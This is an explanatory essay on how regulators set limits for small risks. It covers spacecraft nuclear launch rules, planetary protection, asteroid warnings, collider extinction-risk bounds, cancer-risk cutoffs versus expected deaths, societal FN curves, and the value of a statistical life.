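Some spacecraft carry plutonium for heat and electricity, and a few have carried reactors. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a reactor on board scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The current American guidelines are in the White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*, a presidential memorandum of August 2019 known as NSPM-20. They allow a lower probability for an accident that would give someone a higher dose:

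| Dose to any member of the public | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| 0.25 to 50 millisieverts | 1 in 100 |
| 50 to 250 millisieverts | 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 250 millisieverts | 1 in 100,000 |

Multiplying the lowest dose in each band by its permitted probability gives 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0025 millisieverts. From one band to the next, the permitted probability therefore falls roughly in proportion as the lowest dose rises. It stays constant above 250 millisieverts, although a dose of several thousand millisieverts would probably be fatal.

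The probability limit in the guidelines also does not depend on how many people are exposed, although the safety report must estimate how many could receive more than 50 millisieverts. An accident that gave 300 millisieverts to one farmer would have the same limit as an accident that gave that dose to everyone in a city.

Under the memorandum, the head of the agency decides whether to approve a government launch unless the chance of a dose above 250 millisieverts is at least 1 in a million. In that case, the president or the president's science office decides. A launch can therefore meet the safety guideline and still need White House approval.

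In a later plan, the White House (2026) calls for NASA to have a reactor for the Moon's surface ready to launch by 2030. It also tells agencies to look for ways to make safety analysis and launch approval more efficient, such as accepting each other's analyses.

### Contaminating other worlds, and this one

Planetary protection is the effort to keep spacecraft from carrying life between worlds. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, writes the policy that most space agencies follow. In the 1960s, COSPAR aimed to keep the chance of contaminating a planet below 1 in 1,000 over the whole first period of exploration, and the spacefaring countries divided that allowance among themselves. It later set a limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission for moons with oceans under their ice, such as Jupiter's moon Europa.

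To check this limit, engineers have traditionally multiplied a series of estimates. Suppose a probe leaves with 100,000 microbes on board and 1 in 10,000 survives the journey and the radiation, which leaves ten. If each survivor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the ocean and multiplying there, the chance of contamination is about

10 × (1 / 100,000) = 1 / 10,000.

Nobody has measured the last factor. If it were 100 times higher, the result would be 1 in 100. A National Research Council committee recommended in 2012 that NASA stop multiplying such poorly known numbers and instead ask a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the destination has liquid water. For Mars landers, agencies have mostly limited the number of bacterial spores on the spacecraft, which they can count.

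Bringing samples back from Mars creates the opposite risk. Cowing (2026) notes in *Isolator/Glovebox Technical Challenges For The Curation Of Samples Returned From Mars* that COSPAR places such missions in a restricted class. The samples must therefore stay contained until scientists have sterilised them or shown that they are safe. In 2012 a study group of the European Science Foundation recommended that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle 10 nanometres across or larger be below 1 in a million. A 10-nanometre particle is smaller than any known virus.

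This figure limits the chance of releasing a particle, which is much higher than the chance of a disaster because the particle would also have to contain something alive that could survive on Earth and do harm. If the chance of all that were also 1 in a million, the chance of a disaster would be 1 in a trillion. The study group had no reliable way to estimate that second probability, so it limited the chance of release, which engineers can control. The limit is therefore strict, but nobody calculated it from the damage a Martian organism might do.

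In November 2026 NASA began looking for new ways to retrieve the Mars samples its Perseverance rover is collecting, after cancelling earlier efforts because of their cost, so none are about to arrive on a NASA spacecraft (Smith, 2026, *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*). The policy is also changing. COSPAR's planetary protection panel endorsed a proposed update to its Mars rules on 29 September (Cowing, 2026, *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*). A month earlier NASA had set up a team to shape its own Mars protocols.

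### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In late January 2025, astronomers calculated a more than 1 percent chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was roughly 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. The International Asteroid Warning Network issued a formal notice, as it does when the chance of impact exceeds 1 percent for an object larger than about 10 metres. A second group, which advises space agencies on deflecting asteroids, starts planning at the same probability for objects larger than about 50 metres.

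The estimate peaked at about 3 percent on 18 February and fell below 1 in 10,000 within a week. Such a rise and fall is normal as observations improve. Suppose the asteroid could be anywhere along a strip a million kilometres long that includes the Earth. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3 percent. If better observations shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.2 percent. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost zero.

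One percent is 10,000 times the chance of injury that the FAA allows for a person near a launch, but it is a threshold for issuing warnings, while the FAA's figure is a limit on risk. The warning level does not imply that a 0.9 percent chance of losing a city is acceptable, and astronomers keep tracking asteroids far below it. An alert takes some telescope time, requires meetings and worries the public, so the main reason not to set the level much lower is to avoid frequent false alarms. The level does not fall for larger asteroids, although astronomers also use the Torino scale, which combines the probability of an impact with its energy.

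### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical "strange matter" that could convert everything it touched into more strange matter. This was unlikely because strange matter would have to be stable, negatively charged strangelets would have to exist, and the collider would have to make one that survived long enough to start a runaway reaction. Critics later raised similar fears about CERN's Large Hadron Collider, mostly that it might create dangerous black holes.

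Physicists replied with the cosmic-ray argument. Particles from space have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years, many with more energy than any collider can produce. The Moon and the stars should not have survived if such collisions created something that destroys planets. In 2008 CERN's safety group calculated that cosmic-ray collisions on the Earth had already equalled those of about 100,000 Large Hadron Collider programmes, and collisions on the Sun those of about a billion.

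The 3/*n* rule for events that have never been observed gives a rough bound, with *n* now counting collider programmes instead of years. For the Earth that is

3 / 100,000 ≈ 1 / 33,000

for the collider's whole programme. For the Sun it is 3 in a billion. The Earth's survival alone is therefore not very reassuring, and the argument depends on the Sun and other stars.

The comparison with cosmic rays is also imperfect. A cosmic ray usually hits matter at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through a planet. A collider brings two beams together head-on and can create something slow enough to stay. The physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any dangerous strangelets would eventually gather in new stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few explosions for that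 to be common. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) gives their bound as 1 in 500 million for each year that RHIC ran. A panel that included Wit Busza used the Moon's survival instead. For a ten-year run, its revised bounds ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on its assumptions.

Dar and colleagues said their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this is wrong, because a yearly risk of 1 in 500 million makes a disaster more likely than not over that period.

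Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, also shows why the Moon's survival says less than it seems to. In the most cautious case in the Busza panel's first report, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. Its chance of surviving would have been at most about e^−10,000, which is practically zero. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number on the Moon would be only one, and its chance of surviving would be

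e^−1 ≈ 37 percent.

The Moon's survival therefore rules out a large risk but not a risk of 1 in 10,000. The panel had said this case left "a comfortable margin of error", but removed the phrase after Kent criticised it.

All these figures are upper bounds. Kent stresses that the true risk could be zero, and is zero if current theory is right.

### Kent's limit

Nobody had decided beforehand how small the probability had to be. Kent argues that the limit should depend on the expected cost. With 6 billion people alive, Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years allows

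6,000,000,000 × (2 / 100,000,000) = 120

expected deaths. No government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. If people are risk-averse, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

Kent then borrows a standard from British rules on radioactive waste, which require operators to keep working to reduce a risk until it is below 1 in a million a year. The accidents in question would typically kill about five people. Applied to 6 billion people, the same expected loss gives

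(1 / 1,000,000) × (5 / 6,000,000,000) ≈ 1 / 10^15 a year,

or one in a million billion. If future people count equally, and 10 billion people could live on the Earth at any time for another billion years, Kent's limit falls to 1 in 10^22.

The FAA's collective limit gives a figure that looks about as extreme as the first one. If a launch could kill all 8 billion people, keeping expected casualties to 0.0001 would require a probability of no more than about 1 in 80 trillion, roughly 12 times looser than Kent's yearly limit. Of the space limits above, this is the only one under which the permitted probability falls in proportion to the number of people harmed. However, the FAA designed it for falling debris and never had to consider whether anyone could demonstrate such a low probability.

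The comparison is less favourable to Kent in one respect, because the waste rule sets the level at which operators may stop reducing a risk, and its absolute limit is ten times higher. Kent also concedes that a collider has benefits, possibly including a small chance of a discovery that saves many lives. In Kent's view, such benefits could justify a risk but not make it negligible.

Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. This resembles the American nuclear safety goals, which compare a reactor's risk with the risks people nearby already face. Kent objects that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that many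 more die of natural causes.

An earlier limit on extinction risk seems to have had no calculation behind it. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere or the oceans had exceeded three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that limit allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The physicist Hans Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

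### When the safety argument is wrong

Even a limit like Kent's is useful only if somebody can show that an experiment meets it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*).

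Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, and 1 in 1,000 such arguments contains a serious flaw. The overall risk then depends almost entirely on how likely the disaster is if the argument fails:

| Risk if the argument fails | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

The report's figure is roughly right only in the last row. In the first two rows, making the figure a thousand times smaller would make almost no difference.

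The flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 comes partly from a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. This is weak evidence about physics, and the length of the arguments is a better reason for doubt. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a total chance of error of about 0.3 percent. Physicists have also made serious mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

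The cosmic-ray argument had a flaw that went unnoticed for years. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They reasoned that if planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, whereas the Earth formed fairly late. Their new bound on the risk was below 1 in a trillion a year. The flaw therefore turned out not to matter, but it shows that experts can miss errors in a safety argument.

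Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent. They consider it "overly bold" to assume the probability is that low without further argument.

That seems too pessimistic. A mistake in a safety report does not make strange matter stable or negatively charged. If a strangelet disaster required five conditions, each with a 1 in 10 chance given the others, the risk if the safety argument failed would be 1 in 100,000, well below 0.15 percent. The overall risk would still be 1 in a billion, or about six expected deaths, which is far above Kent's limit. Whether the risk is acceptable therefore depends heavily on guesses about unknown physics and on the limit chosen.

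### How physicists answered

The Busza panel mainly replied that theory alone made a disaster at RHIC implausible enough, regardless of the bounds from the Moon. Kent accepts that this may be defensible, but notes that the public had heard that the bounds were sufficient by themselves. Michelangelo Mangano of CERN has spoken of probabilities below 1 in 10^40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord and colleagues' formula is especially relevant to a number this small, because nobody can be that sure an argument is correct.

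A better answer is to give several arguments, each of which would work if the previous one failed. Giddings and Mangano did this in 2008 for the tiny black holes that a collider might make. They argued that such a black hole should evaporate at once. If it did not, it should keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would also have made charged black holes, and the Earth would have stopped them, so the Earth's survival would count as evidence of safety. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap fast ones, yet astronomers observe very old stars of these kinds.

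If the three arguments were fully independent and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be 1 in a billion. They are not fully independent, because the same physicists made them and some of the theory overlaps. Ord and colleagues still consider the three arguments together much stronger than any one alone, though they do not think the combination should settle the matter.

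Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for pencils because nobody has suggested how dropping one could cause a catastrophe, but people have suggested how a collider could, and the dispute is over how seriously to take those suggestions. Germany's constitutional court faced the same question and required a coherent account of the danger before the state had to respond.

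Kent wants governments to agree on limits for acceptable risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and to include experts with no stake in it. Ord and colleagues suggest having a second team try to show that the danger is real. That team could find errors in the first team's safety argument, but it could not decide how much risk the rest of the world should bear.

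## Is a negligible risk to each person still negligible when millions bear it?

Kent's limit for colliders was extremely low because it allowed for everyone on Earth. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary hazards. Suppose a food additive gives each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. The expected number of cases is

340,000,000 × (1 / 1,000,000) = 340,

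or about five a year over 70 years. Now suppose a leaking waste site gives each of 500 neighbours a risk of 1 in 10,000. The expected number of cases is

500 × (1 / 10,000) = 0.05,

so most likely nobody will ever get cancer from the site. A regulator who limits individual risk to 1 in 100,000 will forbid the waste site and permit the additive, although the additive causes 6,800 times as many cases.

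### The case against individual risk tests

Adler's *Against "Individual Risk"* (2005) compares three hazards that each give everyone exposed a one-in-a-million risk of death. A waste dump exposes 10,000 people, a workplace chemical a million, and a chemical in drinking water 100 million. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.01, 1 and 100. The chance of at least one death is about 1 percent for the dump, 63 percent for the workplace and nearly 100 percent for the water. A regulator who looks only at individual risk has to treat all three alike.

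One defence of tests of individual risk is that many chemicals would kill somebody in a large enough population, so an agency needs a low threshold to decide which ones deserve attention. Adler replies that the agency could use expected deaths as its measure instead. American programmes that deal with accidents rather than disease generally already do this.

Tests of individual risk also give companies a reason to spread a risk over more people. Suppose the owner of an incinerator builds a taller chimney, which exposes a million people to a risk of 1 in 10 million each instead of 500 people to a risk of 1 in 10,000 each. The highest individual risk falls a thousandfold, but the expected number of cases doubles, from 0.05 to 0.1.

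Adler also objects to the kind of probability that agencies use. They usually treat individual risk as a frequency, meaning the share of people with a given exposure who would die from it. Adler thinks they should use the degree of belief that the evidence supports. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a chemical causes cancer at all, and that if it does, it kills 1 in 100,000 of the people exposed. The frequency is either zero or 1 in 100,000, and nobody knows which. The degree of belief that a particular person will die is one in a million, and officials need this figure to compare the chemical with other hazards.

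### The fairness defence

In the 1970s, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, distinguished two ways of valuing harm, which Khlaaf and West (2025) describe in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. In what Starr called a societal value system, an accident counts in proportion to the total harm it causes. In an individual value system, each further day of disability for the same person counts for more than the last, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Starr thought democracies use a mixture of the two, while autocracies and armies rely too heavily on the societal system.

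The individual system makes sense for disability, because someone disabled for a year can lose a job or a home, which rarely happens after a single day. It is harder to apply to cancer risk, because people who get cancer from the additive are just as ill as people who get it from the waste site. Concentrating the risk on a few neighbours therefore does not make any single case worse.

A risk that would cost too much to remove may still be unfair to the people living with it. HSE describes an "equity-based" approach to regulation, which starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this often means setting a maximum individual risk. Without one, an agency could leave a small group unprotected whenever protecting it cost too much. Suppose a factory gives each member of a family of four a 1 in 10 lifetime risk of death, and a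 filter that would remove the risk costs $10 million. The filter would prevent 0.4 expected deaths, at $25 million per death. An agency willing to spend only $10 million per death would leave the family at risk.

This is a good argument for a ceiling on individual risk, but it does not justify a floor below which risks are ignored. A regulator can protect the family and also act on the additive. HSE's three bands already combine a ceiling with a comparison of costs and benefits.

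Some philosophers try to defend a floor on grounds of fairness. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a policy is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principle behind it, and contractualists normally compare objections one person at a time instead of adding them up. A person facing a one-in-a-million risk has only a weak objection to allowing the additive, while a worker who would lose a job has a stronger objection to banning it. But the regulator can expect about 340 people to get cancer, and each of them will eventually have a much stronger objection than the worker. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge the policy by the risks people face beforehand or by what happens to them.

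### What American agencies did

American agencies have considered both individual risk and expected deaths, as Travis, Richter and colleagues found in *Cancer risk management* (1987), the survey of 132 federal decisions that Kelly cited. They searched regulatory notices and supporting documents for the risk estimates officials had when deciding whether to regulate a carcinogen. They recorded the lifetime risk of the most exposed person and, where they could, the number of people exposed and the expected number of cancer deaths.

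They took the agencies' estimates at face value, even though most were upper limits. For example, they list 1,200 deaths a year for the sweetener saccharin, but the FDA said the true number lay anywhere between zero and 1,200.

For public exposures, agencies acted on every chemical with an individual risk above 4 in 1,000. Apart from one FDA decision, they never acted on a risk below one in a million. Both levels shifted when Travis and colleagues took expected deaths into account and added 19 decisions about workplaces:

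| Expected deaths | Agencies always acted above | Agencies never acted below |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | About 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Up to about 250 a year | About 3 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

On this pattern, the additive and the waste site are both borderline cases, because their risks are at the level below which agencies never acted. Between the two levels, agencies regulated a chemical if doing so cost less than $2 million per life saved, although Travis and colleagues had limited data on this.

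The EPA, for example, declined to regulate radioactive emissions from elemental phosphorus plants because it expected few deaths and because of other factors such as cost. The most exposed person faced a risk of about 1 in 1,000, and the agency said this might well have led it to regulate if individual risk had been the only criterion. The National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* lists other sources that regulators tolerated in the 1980s, including lead smelters with an individual risk of 3 in 1,000.

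In the 58 cases where Travis and colleagues knew how many people were exposed, that number did not by itself predict whether the risk was regulated. One likely reason is that most exposed people receive a much lower dose than the most exposed person, so a large exposed population does not always mean many deaths.

The survey is better evidence of practice in the early 1980s than of any lasting principle. Only six of the decisions behind the table were made before 1980, when agencies generally treated one in a million as negligible for a population of any size. The EPA's later air pollution rules also give individual risk more weight, since a risk of 1 in 1,000 is ten times the level the agency now presumes acceptable.

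### A cutoff that depends on the population

An agency could instead fix the expected number of deaths and let the permitted individual risk vary. In a chapter of Whipple (1987), *De Minimis Risk*, Joshua Menkes and Scott Frey show where this leads. If a hazard may cause only one expected death in 1,000 years, the permitted yearly risk is one in a million for each of 1,000 people. For each of 250 million people, it is

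(1 / 1,000) ÷ 250,000,000 = 1 / 250,000,000,000.

Almost anything sold nationwide would exceed that limit.

Whipple suggests a compromise in which the permitted yearly risk of death is 1 in 100,000 for groups of fewer than 1,000 people, 1 in a million for groups of up to a million, and 1 in 10 million for the whole country, which then had 230 million people. At these limits, the largest population in each category would have 0.01, 1 and 23 expected deaths a year. The permitted individual risk falls as the population grows, but not fast enough to keep the number of expected deaths constant.

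A national agency has some reason to accept this, because banning a product that everyone uses usually costs more than banning one that few people use. But the higher cost is a reason to compare the cost of a ban with the lives it would save, and it does not make 23 deaths a year negligible.

### Many deaths at once

The expected number of deaths is the same for 100 accidents that each kill one person as for one accident that kills 100. Engineers show the difference with a frequency-number curve, or FN curve. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people. Each step along either axis is normally a factor of ten. The regulator draws a line on the chart, and the curve for a chemical works should stay below it.

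HSE's criterion is a single point on such a chart. HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from studies of the refineries and chemical stores at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the studies, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit other hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

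The traditional Dutch guideline for "group risk" from industrial sites is a line. The permitted yearly frequency is 1 in 100,000 for accidents that kill ten or more people, and it falls with the square of the number of deaths:

*F* = 0.001 / *N*².

On a chart, this line has a slope of −2. The table compares it with a line of slope −1 drawn through the British point:

| Deaths | British point extended at slope −1 | Dutch guideline |
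|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so deaths multiplied by frequency stays the same. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times rarer. The safety consultancy Risktec's *Societal risk criteria* notes that a steep line builds in an aversion to multiple deaths, and that regulators' lines vary widely between countries. At 50 deaths, the Dutch line is 500 times stricter than the British point. However, Dutch authorities could approve a site above the line if they justified the decision. Since 2024, Dutch planning law has relied mainly on mapped danger zones around hazardous sites.

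The steeper line can favour the design with more expected deaths. Suppose one design for a plant has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people, and another has a 1 in 5 million yearly chance of one that kills 100. The first has 0.0001 expected deaths a year and just meets the Dutch guideline. The second has a fifth as many but breaks the guideline.

Some extra aversion to large accidents is reasonable, because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community, and because estimates for rare accidents tend to be less reliable. But the Dutch line in effect treats each death in an accident that kills 1,000 people as 100 times worse than a death in one that kills ten. Estimating the additional harm directly would be better than assuming that it grows this quickly.

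Public alarm is also a poor guide to the right slope, because it depends on more than the number of deaths. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. The government then introduced licences for adventure centres, even though deaths had been rare. HSE attributes the licensing to "societal concerns", a concept its *Valuation of health and safety benefits* calls "arguably somewhat elusive and nebulous".

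Britain has applied its criterion loosely. By 2009, official estimates put about 50 of the country's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites above it. Even if all 50 had been exactly at the limit, such an accident would be expected at one of them about once a century. According to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, inspectors should consider the possibility of many deaths at once when deciding whether a precaution costs too much. But under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the policy was not to enforce improvements where the risk was purely societal, and operators were to make the cheaper ones voluntarily.

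### Many small sources

A person can also face many risks that are each below a cutoff. A hundred sources that each carry a lifetime risk of 1 in a million add up to a risk of about 1 in 10,000, and a thousand add up to about 1 in 1,000. Menkes and Frey blame the division of work between agencies, because each agency can treat risks outside its field as another agency's responsibility.

The total risk depends on how many sources there are, so a sensible cutoff for one source should too. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* gives this as the reason proposed cutoffs for radiation have usually been looser than those for food additives, which are far more numerous. It treats a single substance that reaches people by several routes as a smaller concern, because one or two routes normally account for most of the risk, so the total is unlikely to be more than several times the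 risk from the largest.

Radiation experts have argued for decades about whether to add up tiny doses across a population. The sum is called the collective dose, and its unit is the person-sievert. If everyone in the United States received an extra microsievert a year, about as much as natural sources deliver in three or four hours, the collective dose would be 340 person-sieverts. At a fatal cancer risk of 1 in 20,000 per millisievert, each person's yearly risk would be 1 in 20 million, and the expected number of deaths would be

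340,000,000 × (1 / 20,000,000) = 17 a year.

Whipple describes a 1980s proposal by researchers at Britain's National Radiological Protection Board to ignore a source only if it passed two tests. No individual could receive more than a microsievert a year, and the collective dose could not be much above one person-sievert. The American example would barely pass the first test and would fail the second by a factor of 340. The researchers based the second test on the cost of analysis. The Board valued preventing one person-sievert at £2,000, and even a simple study cost £1,000 to £10,000, so studying a smaller collective dose would usually cost more than it could save.

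In 2007 the International Commission on Radiological Protection advised against calculating cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations, because the estimates are so uncertain. It also warned that a single total can hide who receives the dose and when. For example, 340 person-sieverts could mean a microsievert for everyone in a country of 340 million or a dangerous dose for a few hundred people, so a regulator also needs to know the individual doses.

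Uncertainty is a weaker reason to avoid the calculation. If risk is proportional to dose, about 17 people will die each year, however many people share the total dose. If a microsievert is harmless, nobody will die, whether millions of people receive it or a town of 500. The uncertainty is about the risk to each person, so it is no reason to stop multiplying that risk by the number of people who bear it.

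## Should small risks be cut off or valued in proportion?

American agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to decide whether preventing an expected death is worth the cost. The VSL is the amount people would pay for a small reduction in risk, divided by the size of that reduction. In Britain, HSE uses a figure of £1,336,800 per prevented death for the same purpose. A regulator with such a figure can put a price on any risk, however small, and doesn't need a threshold below which risks count for nothing.

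### Where the value comes from

Economists mostly infer the VSL from wages. They compare workers who have similar education, experience and industries but whose jobs differ in the risk of death. Suppose one job carries an extra yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and pays $1,300 a year more for that reason. The implied value is

$1,300 ÷ (1 / 10,000) = $13 million.

Together, 10,000 such workers receive $13 million for bearing one expected death, though none of them has agreed to die for that sum. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* describes other evidence from what people pay for safer cars and bicycle helmets and from their answers to structured surveys.

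Each method has weaknesses. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and those who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than other people. Surveys can cover a wider range of people and risks, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they name.

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets the figure at $14.2 million in 2025 prices, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and incomes have risen. The EPA has long used a base value of $7.4 million in 2006 prices, or about $11.5 million in 2024 prices before any adjustment for higher incomes. The examples below use $13 million.

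The method is linear in probability, so halving a risk reduction halves its value. To see why this is reasonable for small risks, let *U* be how much better it is for a woman to be alive than dead, and let *m* be the value to her of one more dollar, on the same scale. Reducing her risk of death by Δ*p* is worth Δ*p* × *U* to her, and paying *x* dollars costs her about *x* × *m*. The most she would pay is therefore

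*x* = Δ*p* × (*U* / *m*),

and *U* / *m* is her VSL. The formula works as long as the payment is too small to change how much she values another dollar.

Removing a one-in-a-million risk is therefore worth $13 to one person, about the price of lunch. For 340 million people it is worth

340,000,000 × $13 ≈ $4.4 billion.

### Two rules for one chemical

Suppose a chemical in food packaging gives every American a lifetime risk of death of 0.5 in a million, and replacing it would cost $500 million. The expected number of deaths is 170, and preventing them is worth

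170 × $13 million ≈ $2.2 billion.

(A real analysis would give less weight to deaths that occur decades from now.) A regulator who ignores risks below one in a million counts this benefit as zero and leaves the packaging unchanged, while one who uses the linear rule replaces the chemical, for a net gain of $1.7 billion.

The 200 neighbours of the factory that makes the chemical each face a risk of 50 in a million. The expected number of deaths is therefore 0.01, and preventing them is worth $130,000. A $20 million filter would bring everyone's risk below one in a million. If one in a million is a legal limit, the owner has to buy the filter, at a cost of about $2 billion per expected death prevented. The linear rule would reject the filter. Even a British regulator who multiplied the benefit by ten, to allow for gross disproportion, would require the owner to spend no more than $1.3 million.

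A regulator who used the cutoff in both cases would spend $20 million to prevent a hundredth of a death but refuse to spend $500 million to prevent 170 deaths.

### Arguments for a cutoff

The British radiation researchers gave the cost of analysis as their reason for ignoring sources with a very small collective dose. That reason justifies ignoring risks whose total value is small, but not ignoring risks just because their probability is small. Removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth $13,000 if 1,000 people bear it, and $4.4 billion if the whole US population does.

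Low-dose estimates are also unreliable. The EPA's upper-bound cancer figures work well for screening against a cutoff, but the linear rule needs a best estimate, and multiplying an upper bound by $13 million will overstate the benefit. This uncertainty doesn't justify counting the benefit as zero. If a chemical has a 10 percent chance of posing a one-in-a-million risk and a 90 percent chance of being harmless, removing it from the whole country is still worth about $440 million.

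People also find small probabilities hard to think about. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, asked 67 Harvard law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description of the risk, and others read a gruesome account of the cancer. The last column divides the average payment by the risk:

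| Description | Risk | Average payment | Implied value per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $24 million |
| Plain | 1 in a million | $59 | $59 million |
| Gruesome | 1 in 100,000 | $250 | $25 million |
| Gruesome | 1 in a million | $211 | $211 million |

If the students had valued risk in proportion, the last column would be roughly constant. The sample was small, and the students had to choose from a list on which the lowest amount above zero was $25, so nobody could answer $13. But other experiments had similar results. In one that Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe, the median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance.

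These results are a good reason not to base a VSL on surveys about one-in-a-million risks. Wage studies avoid part of the problem because they use larger risks, typically a few deaths per 100,000 workers a year, but applying their results to much smaller risks is still an extrapolation. A regulator might also prefer a cutoff because the public can more easily understand that a product is below the line than follow a calculation.

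There is also a political argument for cutoffs. Many people find it offensive to weigh lives against money, and some laws forbid it. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* points out that a cutoff lets an agency ignore trivial risks without openly making that comparison. This makes the agency's work easier, but whoever chose the cutoff still made a trade-off, and the public cannot see what it was.

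### Arguments for proportion

The main argument for valuing small risks in proportion is consistency. The money spent on the factory's filter could have prevented far more deaths elsewhere, and an agency can notice this if it uses the same price per expected death for every risk.

The linear rule also avoids a sudden jump in value at a threshold. With a cutoff at one in a million, removing a risk from the whole country is worth $4.4 billion if the risk is exactly at the cutoff and nothing if it is 1 percent lower. No laboratory can measure a cancer risk that precisely. With a cutoff, the value can also depend on how officials group their decisions. If two chemicals each carry a risk of 0.6 in a million, banning both in one rule is worth $5.3 billion, but banning them in two separate rules is worth nothing.

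An agency can combine the two methods by using a cutoff to decide which risks to study and then valuing the remaining risks in proportion. The cutoff should preferably take account of the number of people exposed.

### The EPA and deaths from fine particles

Fine particles, known as PM2.5, are specks of soot and other matter small enough to travel deep into the lungs. They are a good test of the two methods because they spread a small risk over a very large population. In 2024, according to Great Lakes Now, the EPA estimated that its carbon rule for power plants would cost industry $0.98 billion a year and bring $6.3 billion a year in health benefits, including about 1,200 fewer early deaths. Averaged over the whole population, those deaths amount to a risk of about 3.5 in a million per person.

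In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on such benefits. It announced the change in its economic analysis of a rule for gas-burning turbines, arguing that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision" (EPA, 2026). It objected especially to assigning one average value to every ton of a pollutant, a shortcut that ignores the greater harm done by a ton released near a city than by one released in a desert. The agency will still estimate emissions and says it will return to money values once it has enough confidence in its models. The policy covers all proposals from the EPA's air office, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

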